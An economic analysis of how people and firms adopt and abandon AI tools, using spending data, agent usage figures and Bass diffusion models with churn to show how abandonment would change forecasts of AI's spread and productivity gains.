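The routes can overlap. If a company requires a programmer to use an agent, and the agent works on her code overnight, her use belongs in both of the last two rows. No public dataset divides AI use by route, so the evidence has to come from log-ins, bills and the hours and days when firms use AI.

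### Built-in and compulsory AI

Software suppliers can put AI in front of people who did not seek it out. Okta, whose products manage employees' log-ins, analysed records from more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026. In those records, Anthropic had more monthly users than any other company that started out in AI, but fewer than a tenth as many as Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Copilot. The Microsoft 365 figure shows how many people Microsoft can reach but is little guide to how many use its AI, because someone who logs in to read her email is counted even if she has never used Copilot.

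How suppliers charge affects how soon they notice that users have lost interest. When staff stop using an AI feature, a firm that pays per use sees its bill fall straight away, while one that pays per seat pays the same at least until renewal. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026), 14% of established software suppliers had billed for an AI feature in the past year, up from 8% a year earlier. Most of them charged only by the seat, but products billed by use took 36% of spending on these features, up from 24%. The median business paying by use spent 10.6 times as much as the median business paying only by the seat. As usage billing spreads, spending data should show abandonment of built-in AI sooner.

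When an employer makes AI compulsory, its workers have little say in whether they use it. If management changes its mind, thousands of people may cut back in the same week. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Amazon and Meta had scrapped their token-use leaderboards in May, and that Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other companies were steering staff towards cheaper models by default.

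Cost seems to have driven these decisions more than fatigue did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, mentions many news stories about companies exceeding their AI budgets, and estimates that Meta spends about $50,000 or more per employee per year at list prices. When a company cuts this kind of spending, its keenest users use AI less, but the number of users may not change. This is the opposite of what happens when occasional users get bored and stop using it.

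### A few firms do most of the spending

Ramp's figures for monthly AI spending per employee cover only firms that pay for AI. For the top groups, each figure is the median firm's spending. The October figures come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Firms paying for AI | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $650 | $801 |
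| Top 1% | $7,401 | About $10,200 |

In July, the top 1% spent about 620 times as much per employee as the median firm. Kharazian calls growth at the median firm sluggish, which is true in dollars, since spending rose only about $4 in three months. But the median firm kept up in percentage terms, rising 37% compared with 28% for the top 1%. The 28% is measured from the July figure of about $8,000 that Ramp published after more payments came in. Late payments may have raised the other July figures too, so the percentages are rough.

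The median business with 100 or more employees spent $3.39 per employee on AI in July, enough for $20 monthly subscriptions for about one employee in six. Venture-backed companies, whose investors often push them to use the latest tools, spent a median of $76.29.

A survey that doesn't depend on Ramp's customers found a similar pattern. Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, about $17 a month. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800, about $233 a month. Ramp's $650 for the top tenth is higher partly because it describes the middle of that group, while the Atlanta Fed's figure is the minimum.

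Ramp tracks subscriptions, coding agents and metered access to models separately, but its summer report doesn't give each one's share of spending. Anthropic's accounts partly fill this gap for one large supplier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers paying for what they used rather than from individual subscriptions. Metered use still often involves a person, however, since a programmer who instructs a coding agent all day can run up the same kind of charge as an unattended bot.

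Programmers probably account for much of that metered use. In October, 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department came from engineering teams. Kharazian also reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

With spending this concentrated, total revenue can hold up while many customers leave. Suppose 1,000 firms spend a total of $100,000 a month on AI, and ten of them account for $80,000. If half of the other 990 cancel, suppliers lose about $10,000 a month. The ten heavy spenders can make up that loss by spending 12.5% more, even though almost half of the firms have stopped paying for AI.

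By the same arithmetic, suppliers are vulnerable to cuts by the heavy spenders. If the ten firms spent 12.5% less, suppliers would lose as much revenue as if 495 ordinary customers left. SemiAnalysis thought the largest customers were very unlikely to cut back in 2026, and estimated that even Meta provided only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue. But Kharazian points out that the top 1% are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Companies this similar could cut back together, for instance if their investors provided less money.

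Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about two-thirds of what it had earned in the previous six months. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which would delay any fall in revenue if customers lost interest.

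Spending per employee in the top 1% of firms is also a poor guide to total growth. It rose by 9% in October, while total AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65%. If the firms that provide 80% of revenue had all increased their spending by 9%, that alone would have raised the total by about 7%. The median firm in the top 1% may be fairly small, so an increase in its spending can raise the published figure without adding much to the total. Growth in spending can also understate growth in use, because prices are falling. Over the four weeks to late October, the number of tokens Ramp recorded rose by 37%, while spending on them rose by 9%.

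### How much AI runs unattended

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses use much less AI on Sundays than on Mondays. The difference would be small if agents did most of the work without people. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of company card transactions. Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

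The Sunday figure is consistent with a fair amount of unattended AI use. An agent that runs evenly all week does one-seventh of its work, or 14.3%, on Sunday. If such agents generated all of Sunday's tokens, they would account for 44% of the week's use. Their true share is probably far lower, because some people do work on Sundays. The upper limit, calculated the same way, has fallen from 69% in late 2025.

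Some automation also runs mostly during office hours. A system that processes invoices does little at the weekend because few suppliers send invoices then, and a bot that helps business customers is busiest when those customers are at work. Both would follow the weekly pattern that Stevens attributes to employees. The pattern is therefore good evidence against large numbers of agents writing software around the clock, but weaker evidence against automated office processes.

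Ramp's first figures for August showed a drop in spending by the heaviest AI users. Ramp suggested that engineers might have been on holiday, and noted earlier declines around November and December. The August drop shrank or vanished as more payments came in, but if the year-end declines are real, even the firms that spend the most on AI use less of it when their employees take time off.

### Personal agents in late 2026

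Consumers are starting to get agents that act without a new request each time. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". On 2 December it made them available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

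Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so an organisation that doesn't want them has to turn them off. A count of employees with access to a dot will therefore include people who never asked for one and may never give it a task. There seem to be no public figures yet on how many people keep using them.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on 8 September. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that Americans downloaded it about 10.2 million times in around 40 days, and that seven-day retention was 30%. Retention measures of this kind usually count only people who use the app on the seventh day itself, so the other 70% could easily include people who still use it a few days a week.

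Meta's advertising probably lowered retention. Muse accounted for an estimated 39% of Meta's advertising spending in early October, up from 23% in September. Heavy advertising attracts people with only a mild interest, who are more likely to leave than those who sought the agent out. The retention figure also comes from the agent's first weeks, so it doesn't measure how many people stay once they have connected their email and calendar and would have to disconnect them to leave.

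App use may be the wrong thing to measure for an agent. If Muse tracks flight prices for a month and sends a message when one drops, its user may open the app once and still get what she wanted. Figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* suggest that some people use it this way. A few weeks after launch, more than 3 million people a week were giving Muse at least one prompt and more than 4 million were using it in some way, so roughly a quarter of weekly users gave it no instructions that week. Some may have been reading the results of earlier requests, while others may have opened the app and closed it again.

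Abandonment is harder to recognise with an agent than with a chatbot. A person who loses interest may forget to disconnect the agent, which then keeps checking her accounts and counts as active. A better test of use would be whether she still acts on what it sends her or approves what it proposes to do.

### Supervisors and customers

An agent that doesn't need a willing user at each step can still need a willing supervisor. Google DeepMind, one of the most advanced AI developers, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure doesn't measure how much work people still do, because a change that an engineer guided with one sentence counts the same as one she half rewrote. The need for people is probably at least as great elsewhere, since most firms in the Census Bureau's survey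 use AI only to assist with tasks.

Automation can therefore concentrate fatigue in fewer people. If an insurer's AI handles 1,000 claims a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 50 hours a day, which requires more than six full-time employees. Checking one in ten takes five hours, which one employee can manage. If that employee grows tired and skims, the AI still handles the same number of claims, but more errors get through. If she quits, the insurer has to replace her, pause the system or let it run unchecked.

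If ten office workers can each choose whether to use a chatbot and one tires of it and stops, AI use falls by about a tenth, whereas one tired checker at the insurer affects all of its AI use. But checking claims is her job, so she can't just stop, and the insurer can train a second checker or rotate the work. Overseeing AI was the most tiring part of using it in BCG's survey, so the insurer would be wise to plan for her fatigue. The employees who used to handle claims may not tire of the AI, because they no longer work with it.

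Customers can refuse automated service too, even though firms introduce it without asking them. A caller who keeps demanding a person forces the firm to pay for both the bot and the employee who eventually answers. If enough callers do this, the firm saves little and may bring back human staff.

Some firms have partly reversed their automation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, then apologised and reversed the decision within weeks.

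A survey of AI use would probably have missed both reversals, because Klarna still used AI and the Australian bank reversed a decision about staffing. The reversals matter more for forecasts of economic impact, which often assume that a firm saves the wages of everyone whose work AI takes over. Two well-known cases can't show how common such reversals are. Customers may also object less to better bots than to those available in 2025.

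### Where deployment moves fastest

Customer service is the best recent candidate for rapid deployment without individual consent. Kharazian reports that support and customer success teams accounted for 0.8% of classified AI spending in June 2026 and 13.3% in October. He thinks they may be running customer service chatbots. Support managers can check quickly whether a bot works, since they already record how many complaints their teams resolve and how long each takes. However, because spending is so concentrated, a handful of large firms could have produced much of the jump. Kharazian also notes that the jump was much smaller than the growth in engineering early in the year.

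A firm that automates a whole process needs only a few people to agree. If its managers decide in March that a bot will answer all routine emails, the bot can be answering most of them by April. A law firm that buys an assistant for 200 solicitors has to persuade them one by one, and any of them can go back to drafting by hand after a bad experience. Adoption at the law firm will probably follow something like an S-shaped curve. At the first firm it will jump, and it can drop just as suddenly if the managers turn the bot off.

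Software engineering is an exception to this pattern. Programmers have considerable freedom in how they work, yet their departments spend more on AI than all others combined. Pressure from employers explains some of that spending, but METR's developers turned down paid work because they didn't want to do half of it without AI. Letting each professional decide slows deployment mainly when a tool is only slightly useful or hard to trust. Professionals may adopt a clearly useful tool faster than their employer can budget for it.

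Many organisations will deploy AI quickly for some tasks and slowly for others. A hospital's managers could hand appointment reminders to an AI system in a few weeks, while each doctor was still deciding whether to let AI draft her notes.

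## How abandonment changes the numbers in a forecast

If solicitors at a law firm take up AI one by one, they can also give it up that way. A forecast of how fast AI will spread through the firm therefore needs the rate at which solicitors stop using it as well as the rate at which they start.

### The Bass model with leavers

In 1969 the American marketing scholar Frank Bass published *A New Product Growth Model for Consumer Durables*, which gave the S-shaped curve a simple equation. Some people buy a product because of advertising or other outside influence, and others because people around them already have it. If x is the share of potential users who have the product, then

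dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

The left side is the growth in that share per year, and 1 − x is the share of people who don't yet have the product. The parameter p is the strength of outside influence, and q is the pull of existing users. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, non-users start using the product at a rate of 2% a year when nobody has it and 22% a year when half of people do.

Like the traditional measure of adoption, the model does not account for people who stop using a product. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) describe the model's classic setting as a single market with one supplier, in which everyone is connected to everyone else. The AI market, which has rival suppliers, is very different.

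Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, adapted the model to services, whose growth they compare to filling a leaking bucket. In simplified form, their equation is

dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x) − δx

where δ is the yearly rate at which users leave. Growth stops when as many people leave as join. Setting the right side to zero gives qx² + (p + δ − q)x − p = 0, and the positive solution is the ceiling, c:

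c = [(q − p − δ) + √((q − p − δ)² + 4pq)] / 2q

If nobody leaves, the square root equals q + p and the ceiling is 100%. If δ is 0.10, the ceiling is (0.28 + 0.332) / 0.8, or about 76.5%. Everyone may still try the product eventually, but no more than that share will be using it at any one time.

| Leaving rate (δ) | Using after 5 years | Using after 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 76% | 100% |
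| 0.10 | 19% | 52% | 76.5% |
| 0.20 | 15% | 34% | 54% |
| 0.49 | 7% | 11% | 12.5% |

Leaving also slows growth toward the ceiling. With δ at 0.10, use takes 9.7 years to reach 50%, compared with 7.4 years if nobody leaves. The slowdown is hard to see early on, since the two curves are less than two percentage points apart after three years.

The original equation has a slightly lower ceiling, because Libai and colleagues multiply q by (1 − δ) on the grounds that people who leave stop recommending the service. With δ at 0.10, that lowers the ceiling from 76.5% to 74%. They applied the original equation to three American services:

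| Service | Yearly leaving rate | Potential subscribers | Ceiling on subscribers | Ceiling as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 8% | 254.8 million | 209.1 million | 82% |
| Online banking | 16% | 55.3 million | 42.9 million | 78% |
| Cable television | 16.5% | 144.9 million | 74.7 million | 52% |

Online banking and cable lost customers at almost the same rate, but banking could get much closer to its full potential because its users influenced others about twice as strongly (q was 0.84, against 0.40 for cable). Libai and colleagues calculate that cutting banking's rate of customer loss to 5% would have added 8.9 million subscribers. The cable estimates are less reliable because the estimated potential of 144.9 million is well above the number of American households at the time, about 112 million.

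The curve that accounts for leavers has the same mathematical form as an ordinary Bass curve, but with different values of p, q and the ceiling. A forecast fitted to counts of current users therefore already reflects past quitting, while a forecast based on sign-ups needs to be corrected for it. A forecaster who expects the leaving rate to change should also adjust a curve fitted to current users, because its ceiling reflects the old rate.

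### What a 4% monthly cancellation rate would imply

According to Ramp, OpenAI and Anthropic each lose 4% of their business customers a month, which compounds to 39% a year. The matching value of δ is 0.49, which is higher than 0.39 because δ applies continuously to a shrinking group of customers.

If businesses gave up AI altogether at that rate, the model with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 would cap use at 12.5%. Use is already higher, at 56.8% of businesses in Ramp's latest figures and about 20% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey.

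Either businesses are leaving AI more slowly than they cancel individual suppliers, or the assumed p and q are too low. The ceiling is very sensitive to both when the leaving rate is high:

| Assumed pull | Ceiling at δ = 0.10 | Ceiling at δ = 0.20 | Ceiling at δ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, q = 0.4 | 76.5% | 54% | 12.5% |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.4 | 81% | 64% | 32% |
| p = 0.02, q = 0.8 | 88% | 76% | 42% |

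A q of 0.4 looks too low for the businesses on Ramp. Anthropic's share of them was below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat, and Ramp put it at 43.8% in August 2026. If Anthropic was losing 4% of its customers a month throughout, q must have been above 0.8 for it to reach that share.

If the leaving rate δ were 0.49, q would have to be about 1.1 to keep 56.8% of businesses paying. Each year, about 28 of every 100 businesses would have to start or restart paying, out of the 43 not paying at any one time. That isn't impossible, so the gap between 12.5% and 56.8% doesn't prove on its own that most cancelling firms keep using AI. But a forecaster who puts the 4% into the model as a leaving rate must also assume an extraordinary number of new or returning customers.

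More direct evidence comes from what firms buy besides the product they cancelled. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52% of businesses using Anthropic or OpenAI used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. The Information reported that businesses were cancelling chatbot subscriptions while corporate spending on AI kept rising, and that some businesses may have been moving to free options after Google began including Gemini in its Workspace apps by default.

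The Belgian mobile operator Mobistar lost 23% of its customers a year. Libai and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its customers switched to rival operators each year and about 7% gave up mobile service. Treating the full 23% as abandonment would therefore overstate the abandonment rate more than threefold.

The split was less favourable at an American satellite radio company, where 63% of the customers who left gave up satellite radio altogether. Libai and colleagues consider that typical of a young technology, and generative AI is young too. But satellite radio had only two suppliers, and few listeners had reason to pay for both.

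Firms that pay only one of the two companies give a better guess at the leaving rate for AI. On the same assumptions as before, April's figures suggest that about 18% of paying businesses would leave AI in a year. That gives a δ of about 0.20 and a ceiling of 54% if q is 0.4, or 76% if q is 0.8. Adoption among businesses on Ramp has already passed 54%.

### When leavers come back

In the equation above, people who leave go back into the pool of non-users and return at the same rate as newcomers start. Libai and colleagues chose this because, if nobody ever returned, every potential user would eventually try the product and leave, and use would fall to zero whatever the values of p and q. They also point to online banking, where some disappointed customers came back once the service became easier to use.

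They had no data on whether former users are easier or harder to attract than new ones. Former users already know what the product does and may need less persuading, but they may also want solid evidence that a second attempt will go better than the first.

A forecaster can allow for either by giving former users their own return rate, a. If u is the share of people who have tried AI and are using it now, then

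du/dt = a(1 − u) − δu

In the long run, u settles at a/(a + δ). Suppose 15% of former users return each year (a = 0.15) and 10% of current users leave (δ = 0.10). Then u settles at 0.15/0.25, or 60%, so of every 100 people who have tried AI, 60 are using it and 40 are not. Each year 6 of the 60 leave and 6 of the 40 come back, so the total stays the same.

Long-run use depends only on the ratio of the return rate to the leaving rate. Doubling the return rate to 0.30 would raise use to 75%, and so would halving the leaving rate to 0.05. A supplier that can't stop people leaving can therefore reach the same level of use by winning them back.

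The return model also fits the earlier result. At the 76.5% ceiling, non-users join at a rate of p + qx, which is about 0.33 a year, and 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10) is again about 76.5%. If former users returned at only 0.15 a year, the share would be 60%, even after everyone had tried the product. A forecaster who assumes former users are as easy to attract as new ones could overestimate the share by 16 points.

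Use can take years to level off. In the same example, 91% of a cohort would be using AI after one year and 79% after three, so a forecaster with one year of data could easily mistake the 91% for lasting retention. The error may be smaller in practice. The model gives everyone the same chance of leaving every year, but real cohorts often lose their least interested members first, and the people who remain leave more slowly.

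Makridis's figures give a rough idea of the two rates for AI at work. About 12% of users stopped between surveys, and a quarter of non-users started. If these rates held, and former users returned as readily as other non-users started, about two-thirds of people who had tried AI would be using it in the long run.

### A retention factor for Acemoglu's estimate

A forecast of economic impact depends on more than the number of users. Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, uses a method that makes the effect of abandonment easy to see. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The method relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a small efficiency gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. For example, if tasks that make up 10% of the economy become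 5% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%.

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or help with them. Using AI would pay for itself within ten years in about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. The average cost saving is about 14.4%, so the gain in productivity over ten years is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%.

That calculation has no term for people who take up AI and then stop. A forecaster can add a retention factor, r, which is the share of the expected gain that survives abandonment:

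Gain = share of tasks × cost saving × r

With r at 0.9, Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes 0.59%. At 0.7 it becomes 0.46%, and at 0.5 it becomes 0.33%.

These reductions may be too large, because the 23% step already removes tasks for which AI isn't worth its cost. Many people who give up AI were probably using it for those tasks, so subtracting for abandonment as well would count the same loss twice. Double counting can also occur if a forecaster replaces the exposure estimates with data on actual use. Bick and colleagues found that exposure explains only some of the variation in who uses AI for what, so their usage figures are a better starting point. But those figures count current users, so they already exclude people who had quit by the time of the survey.

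Disagreement about the other two terms affects the forecast more than any plausible value of r. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Misch and others that used Acemoglu's framework and estimated a gain of about 1.1% for Europe over five years. If abandonment halved that gain, the remaining 0.55% would still be close to Acemoglu's full estimate for the United States over ten years.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all by speeding up research. It argues that greater use of computing in research could double the rate of productivity growth. If that is right, a retention factor based on the average office worker would be a poor guide to AI's total effect. Retention among researchers and engineers would matter more, and some of them, like METR's developers, seem very unlikely to give AI up.

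### Whose departure costs the most

A retention factor of 0.7 is not the same as 30% of users leaving. Imagine 100 users of whom 20 produce 80% of the savings from AI, with the other 80 producing the rest. Thirty of them give it up:

| Who leaves | Users remaining | Share of savings remaining (r) | Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 light users | 70 | 0.925 | 0.61% |
| 6 heavy and 24 light users | 70 | 0.70 | 0.46% |
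| All 20 heavy users and 10 light ones | 70 | 0.175 | 0.12% |

The number of users would be the same in all three cases. The first case is probably closest to what happens when people lose interest. For the Kenyan farmers who switched in and out of hybrid maize, r would have been close to 1. Fatigue is more worrying because it is common among heavy users. The last row is extreme, but the departure of a few exhausted experts could cause a larger loss than the departure of many more bored beginners.

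When users abandon AI, a firm can also lose more than those users' own savings if it needs nearly everyone to use AI before it can change how it works. *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done* (Estrada, 2026) reports a McKinsey finding that only 37% of companies have seen AI affect their bottom line. If rethinking the work produces the larger gains, losing some users could stop a firm from getting them. But some firms may have reorganised because AI was already working well for them.

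Suppose an insurer saves 1% of its costs when claims handlers use AI to draft letters. It could save another 2% by merging two departments, but only if at least 80% of the handlers use AI, because otherwise it has to keep the old procedure running alongside the new one. If 30% of the handlers stop using AI, the direct saving falls to 0.7% and the insurer can't merge the departments. It keeps 0.7% of a possible 3%, so r is about 0.23 even though 70% of the handlers still use AI.

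Acemoglu's formula can't represent this case because it treats each task separately. A forecaster who expects most of the gain from AI to come from reorganised work should use a lower r than one who expects it to come from individuals finishing tasks faster.

### The executives' forecast

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years. Princeton (2026), in notes on a talk by Nicholas Bloom, one of the survey's authors, describes the expected effect as a doubling of productivity growth. It also suggests that managers' expectations may be the best data available, given how little history there is to go on. A uniform retention factor gives these results:

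| Expected gain over three years | r = 1 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average across four countries | 1.4% | 1.26% | 0.98% | 0.7% |
| United States | 2.25% | 2.03% | 1.58% | 1.13% |

With r at 0.7, the doubling of productivity growth would become a rise of about 70%.

A uniform factor hides how unevenly the expected gain is spread across firms. Executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. Sixty percent of firms expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. The firms expecting a large gain therefore contribute about 0.9 percentage points to the average, and those expecting a small gain contribute about 0.6. A few firms expected a loss, which lowers the average to roughly 1.4%.

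All the firms that expected no effect could abandon AI without changing the forecast. If 6% of all firms dropped AI and each had expected a small gain, the forecast would fall from 1.4% to about 1.25%. If each had expected a large gain, it would fall to about 0.95%. Even these figures are uncertain, because expected gains of 6% and 30% were coded the same way.

Executives may also have allowed for staff giving up AI when they answered. They were asked about the effect on their own firm, so a finance director who expected half the staff to lose interest had good reason to give a lower figure. The survey had no question about this, so the table is best read as the correction for executives who assumed that everyone would keep using AI. For executives who had already allowed for the likely losses, the right value of r is 1.

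A second survey gives different estimates depending on how productivity is measured. The internet appendix to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of more than 700 American finance chiefs and other senior financial executives. On average, they said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. When the researchers calculated the gains from the revenue effects the same executives reported, they got only 0.6% and 1.8%. Using the revenue-based measure cuts the 2026 forecast by 40%, as a retention factor of 0.6 would. Applying a retention factor of 0.7 as well would leave about 1.3%.

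Abandonment may affect this forecast more than the three-year one. About 59% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, but 85% expected to in 2026, so part of the expected gain depends on new adopters, and nobody has yet observed how long they will keep using AI. Firms could also easily stop much of their spending on subscriptions, services and training, which a follow-up survey put at 65% of planned AI spending for small firms and 54% for large ones.

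### Delay or permanent loss

Abandonment can delay the gains from AI or permanently reduce them. Suppose a forecast has AI's contribution to productivity growing steadily to 1.4% over three years and then staying there. Abandonment could delay that growth by two years, or it could leave the timing unchanged but limit the contribution to 70% of the forecast level.

| | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
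|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Two-year delay | 0.47% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Permanent loss of 30% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.98% |

After three years the delay looks much worse than the permanent loss, but the economy recovers fully from the delay two years later. In total, the delay costs 2.8% of one year's output. The permanent loss costs 0.42% of output every year once the gain has levelled off, and adds up to more than the delay after about eight years.

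In the Bass model, abandonment lowers the long-run ceiling on use only if people keep leaving. Suppose half of potential users have AI, nobody has been leaving, and a scandal makes a fifth of the users quit in one week. Use drops to 40%. If nobody leaves after that and the quitters are as willing to return as anyone else is to start, use is back at 50% in about 11 months with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, and the ceiling is still 100%. With the same p and q, a steady leaving rate of 0.10 causes no such sudden drop, but it permanently keeps use below 76.5%.

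The reasons firms give for staying away from AI suggest that there will be both temporary and lasting losses. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of firms that had not invested in 2025 considered the technology too immature and 36% had an untrained workforce. Better tools and more training could remove those obstacles, so they mainly cause delay. But 21% said AI didn't apply to their industry, which is more likely to last. Only 7% said they were unimpressed. Some of these firms may never have tried AI, so the shares could be quite different among firms that used it and stopped.

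## The argument for lowering forecasts, premise by premise

Abandonment makes a forecast of AI's spread or economic effect too high only if several separate claims hold. Written out in full, the case for lowering forecasts has five premises:

1. Many people and firms that adopt a technology later stop using it or use it less.
2. AI will follow that pattern.
3. Returning users, and heavier use by those who stay, will not make up for those who leave.
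4. Current forecasts leave this out.
5. Deployment and economic gain depend on the people who leave.

Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. That figure understates the case for lowering forecasts, because each premise can be partly true. If returning users make up for half of those who leave, for example, a forecast still needs to be lowered, but by less.

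### Many adopters stop or cut back

Past abandonment rates support this premise well. Among the Malagasy farmers who tried the new rice method, 40% gave it up, and 48% of users in the British study stopped within about 18 months. Fast early growth doesn't guarantee that users will stay, either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the mobile game Pokémon Go grew at least as fast as ChatGPT in its first weeks.

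The premise is also true of technologies that went on to succeed. Online banking lost about as many customers as it gained in 1999 and still became ordinary. Published leaving rates are probably higher than typical ones too, since researchers studying why people give products up will pick products that people have given up. So the premise is true, but it doesn't distinguish technologies that spread to nearly everyone from those that stalled.

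### AI will follow the pattern

People already leave AI tools much as they left earlier products. Weekly use of Copilot fell by about a third after the first weeks of the trial at 66 firms, and roughly 12% of employees who used AI had apparently stopped by the next time Gallup asked them. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

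But AI improves much faster than the rice method or the maize seed did. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. A person who gave up on AI in December because it got her calculations wrong had a good reason to try it again nine months later.

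She might not find out about the improvement, though. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. These people already had the app open and still missed the improvement, so people who had deleted it were even less likely to notice. Use of thinking models jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to longer thinking automatically. Suppliers can therefore deliver an improvement to existing users without persuading them to try it. They can reach some former users the same way, by building the better model into software those people open every day.

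Frequent releases can bring many people back even if each one brings back only a few. If each of three releases a year brought back one in ten of the people still away, 27% of those who had left would be back within a year. Nobody has measured what share actually returns after each release. Past technologies are a reasonable guide to how readily people will drop AI, but they are much less useful for predicting how long people will stay away.

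### Whether others make up for those who leave

The extra use needed from the remaining users depends on how much those who left had used AI. Suppose 30 of 100 users quit. To restore the total, the other 70 would need to use AI about 18% more if those who quit had used it half as much as the average user, and 150% more if they had used it twice as much as average.

The best case for the premise is that potential new users are running out and heavier use comes from very few customers. Only 5% of Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were very or extremely likely to start within a year. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Those firms' spending can replace the revenue from a thousand cancelled subscriptions, but it doesn't restore use at a law firm whose solicitors have gone back to drafting by hand. Extra use may also be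 worth less than the use it replaces. An engineer who uses twice as many tokens probably doesn't get twice as much done.

Most of the data show that the premise has so far been false for total use and spending. Between Gallup's surveys, more than twice as many workers started using AI as stopped, and organisations that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating nearly four times as many tokens nine months later. The main recent exception is a fall in the Harvard tracker between May and August 2026, which Gallup's August figures don't confirm. The premise could become true once most people who will ever try AI have done so.

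### Whether forecasts already include abandonment

Forecasters start from different quantities, and some of those quantities fall when people quit.

| What the forecast uses | Example | Does it already reflect people who leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | Firms' six-month expectations in the Census survey | Yes, as far as firms foresee it |
| Spending | Superforecasters' prediction of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | Yes, because revenue is what remains after cancellations |
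| Ever-users or sign-ups | ChatGPT's first two months, projected forward | No |
| Exposed tasks | Acemoglu's estimate | Partly |
| Capability | The *AI 2027* scenario | Only where it predicts revenue |

The U.S. Census Bureau asks every firm whether it expects to be using AI in six months. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses said yes. Firms that plan to quit answer no, so this share already excludes them. Subtracting a further share for abandonment would count those planned departures twice.

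Early sign-ups can be a very poor guide to later growth. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. At that pace it would have had about 700 million after another year, but by their account it had only about 200 million. The 100 million and 200 million figures may cover different periods of use, so the slowdown could be smaller than it looks. Even so, most users in the first two months were trying ChatGPT out of curiosity because everyone was talking about it.

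Acemoglu's estimate excludes tasks where AI wouldn't be profitable, and so already leaves out many of the people likely to stop using it. A forecast of firms' AI use based directly on what AI can do doesn't exclude these tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI progressing from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its main claims are about what AI systems will be able to do, so data on office workers cancelling subscriptions would barely affect those claims.

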